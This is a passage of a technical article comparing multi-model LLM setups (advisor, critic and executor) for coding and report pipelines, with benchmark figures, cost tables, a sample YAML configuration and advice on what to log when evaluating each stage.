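Those two runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet had thinking on when it worked alone and off when it had an advisor, and only the advised version used Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding. Turning thinking off could explain some or all of the saving. It may also have lowered the advised score, in which case the advisor helped by more than 2.7 points. A run of Sonnet alone, with thinking off and the same general coding advice in its prompt, would help separate these effects.

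Anthropic also reports higher scores and lower costs for Sonnet with an advisor on two other benchmarks, with thinking off in every run. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the two, neither version used the suggested prompt. These results make it more plausible that an advisor can save money by itself. Anthropic's explanation is that good early advice reduces the number of tool calls and shortens the conversation.

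The largest gain came with a much weaker executor. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor, with thinking off in both runs. The test had 1,266 questions, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less per task.

The pair can also be poor value for money, as a test by Anthropic's own staff shows. In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) tested an agent that decides fictional car insurance claims. He ran each configuration twice on the same ten claims.

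| Configuration | Right, first run | Right, second run | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 | 4 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus advisor | 9 | 7 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9 | 8 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus advisor | 8 | 8 | $0.063 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10 | 10 | $0.050 |
| Opus 5, low effort | 10 | 10 | $0.121 |

Ten claims are too few to rank configurations that differ by one or two answers, but the costs are informative. Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet alone at medium effort and nearly as much as Opus alone at low effort. The agent's instructions, which include a long underwriting manual, and its tool descriptions total about 13,000 tokens. Processing them once at Opus 5's full price costs 6.5 cents, more than a whole claim cost with Sonnet.

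These claims also took only a few steps each, whereas Anthropic recommends the advisor for long tasks. Still, the test shows why any comparison should include both the advisor model alone and the executor at a higher effort setting. Lehrburger tried further changes on Sonnet at medium effort, but only a caching change saved money and kept all ten answers right. It let later claims reuse the stored manual, which cut the cost per claim from 5.0 to 2.3 cents.

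### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, an experimental feature of its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. At launch, the feature used GPT-5.4 to critique the work of Claude models. In May, GitHub made GPT-5.5 available for that role and added a Claude critic for sessions run by GPT models.

Users don't choose the critic. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the software selects a model that contrasts with the one running the session, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. The main agent is supposed to consult it:

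- after planning a substantial change, before writing any code
- partway through a complex piece of work
- after writing tests
- after repeated failures or unexpected results

Users can also request a critique at any time. For each fault, the critic describes the problem, its impact and a specific fix, and marks it as blocking, non-blocking or a suggestion. It has instructions to ignore style and formatting, and to say so if it finds nothing wrong. It can't edit files, so the main agent decides what to do with the criticism.

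Unlike Anthropic's advisor, the critic can search the project's files. In one of GitHub's examples, new code stopped storing a value that three other files still needed. This would have silently broken an email confirmation page. Anthropic's advisor could have caught the problem only if the executor had already opened those files or otherwise had information about them.

GitHub tested the feature on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real software projects. It reports that Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 working alone. In other words,

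(score of the pair − score of Sonnet) / (score of Opus − score of Sonnet) = 0.747

The announcement's text doesn't include any of these three scores. On problems that span at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. If that means percentage points, and if the critic helped less on the remaining problems, as GitHub suggests, then the overall gain was below 3.8 points and the gap between Sonnet and Opus was below about 5.1 points. The gap is so small that different results on a few problems could change the 74.7% considerably.

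GitHub attributes the benefit to using a different model family. But GPT-5.4 may also be a stronger programmer than Sonnet 4.6, and any critic gives the agent a second look at its work. To separate these explanations, GitHub could have Opus 4.6, a strong model from the same family, criticise Sonnet's work, and separately have Sonnet criticise its own work in a fresh call. It should also report GPT-5.4's score when working alone, because users could switch to that model if it matched the pair.

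In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. GitHub ran its test before that audit, and removing the broken tasks could change both the size of the gap and the share of it that the critic closes.

### Other places to set a model

Claude Code offers two further ways to divide work between models. The `opusplan` setting uses Opus in plan mode and Sonnet to carry out the plan. A developer can also define subagents, which handle delegated tasks in separate conversations, and choose a model for each. A subagent instructed to criticise would be similar to the separate critic in a three-stage pipeline.

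Aider, an open-source coding program, has an architect mode that splits the work between two models. One describes the change, and the other, the editor model, turns the description into edits to the files. DSPy, a Python framework for building pipelines from modules, lets developers assign a model to each module, so a drafter, a critic and a reviser can be separate modules with different models.

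Developers can also set reasoning effort separately for each call. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% of the 50 hardest tasks in a coding benchmark at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at maximum effort, for $19.00. With Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, the last step to maximum effort cost 46% more and added only about half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

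On most Claude models, changing the effort setting partway through a conversation makes its cached text unusable. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are exceptions, and Anthropic lists a beta feature that sets effort for each message on Fable 5.1. Separate calls to the same model can share cached text only if they use the same effort and begin with exactly the same text.

Anthropic also provides a command that searches for a good combination of model, effort and prompt. Martin ran it on a customer support task, starting from Opus 4.8 at high effort. Opus 5 at low effort was right on 98.9% of the training tickets at 2.6 cents each. Sonnet 5 at low effort cost 1 cent per ticket but was right on only 88.9%, so a search with fixed prompts would have rejected it. This search added missing rules to its prompt, which raised its accuracy to 98.9%.

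On 14 tickets that the search had not used, the final configuration scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original, and cost about a fifth as much. The difference in scores is equivalent to fewer than two tickets, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

### A configuration for three stages

The configuration below is for a pipeline that writes research reports. Opus 5 drafts and revises, and the cheaper Sonnet 5 critiques. The format is invented, but a short script could read it and call the models.

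```yaml
draft:
  model: claude-opus-5
  effort: medium           # the model name alone doesn't fix its strength
  input: [sources, task]   # sources first, so later calls can reuse the cache
  prompt: draft_v3         # includes every rule the critic will check

critique:
  model: claude-sonnet-5   # reads a lot but writes little
  effort: medium
  input: [sources, task, draft]   # a fresh call without the drafter's thinking
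  max_tokens: 4096         # covers thinking too, so watch for cut-off critiques
  output: [severity, passage, problem, proposed_change]

revise:
  run_if: blocking_issue   # otherwise return the draft unchanged
  also_run_on: 10%         # random sample of approved drafts
  model: claude-opus-5     # no weaker than the drafter
  effort: medium           # same as the draft, to share its cache
  input: [sources, task, draft, critique]
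  prompt: revise_v2        # change only what the critique requires
```

The `run_if` line prevents unnecessary revision of good drafts, but it relies on the critic to detect serious errors. The `also_run_on` line tests whether it does. If revision often improves drafts that the critic approved, the critic is missing too much. When an approved draft is revised, the user should still receive the original until the developer has compared the two versions.

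This is only a starting point for measurement. To try an independent critic, a developer could switch the critic to another company's model. To try a stronger advisor, the developer could use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

The logs have to include enough to score each stage separately:

| What to log | What it reveals |
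|---|---|
| Model version, effort and prompt version for every call | Whether two runs are comparable |
| Input, cached and output tokens for every call, with each model's prices | The cost of each stage |
| Time taken and reason for stopping | Delays and cut-off critiques |
| Full text of the draft, critique and revision | Whether the reviser followed the advice and what else it changed |
| Separate scores for the draft and the revision | Fix rate and break rate |
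| The critic's verdict beside the draft's score | Missed errors and false alarms |
| On a sample, a revision without a critique | What the critique adds |
| On a sample, the reviser's answer without a draft | Whether the reviser is re-solving the task |

When the newest Opus models serve as advisors, the advisor tool returns their advice in encrypted form. The executor receives it as plain text, but the developer can't read it. A developer who wants to study the advice can use Opus 4.8 as the advisor instead, because it returns readable text.

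For reports, the scores in the table have to come from people or from a separate judge model that is given the draft and the revision in both orders. To calculate fix and break rates, the developer also has to either define an acceptable report in advance or mark each required point right or wrong.

Lehrburger recommends around 50 test cases and at least five runs of each configuration before deciding about a live product. That may be enough to compare total cost and overall accuracy, but it gives little information about rare errors. If 90% of the drafts are already acceptable, only five of the 50 cases test whether the pipeline repairs a bad draft.
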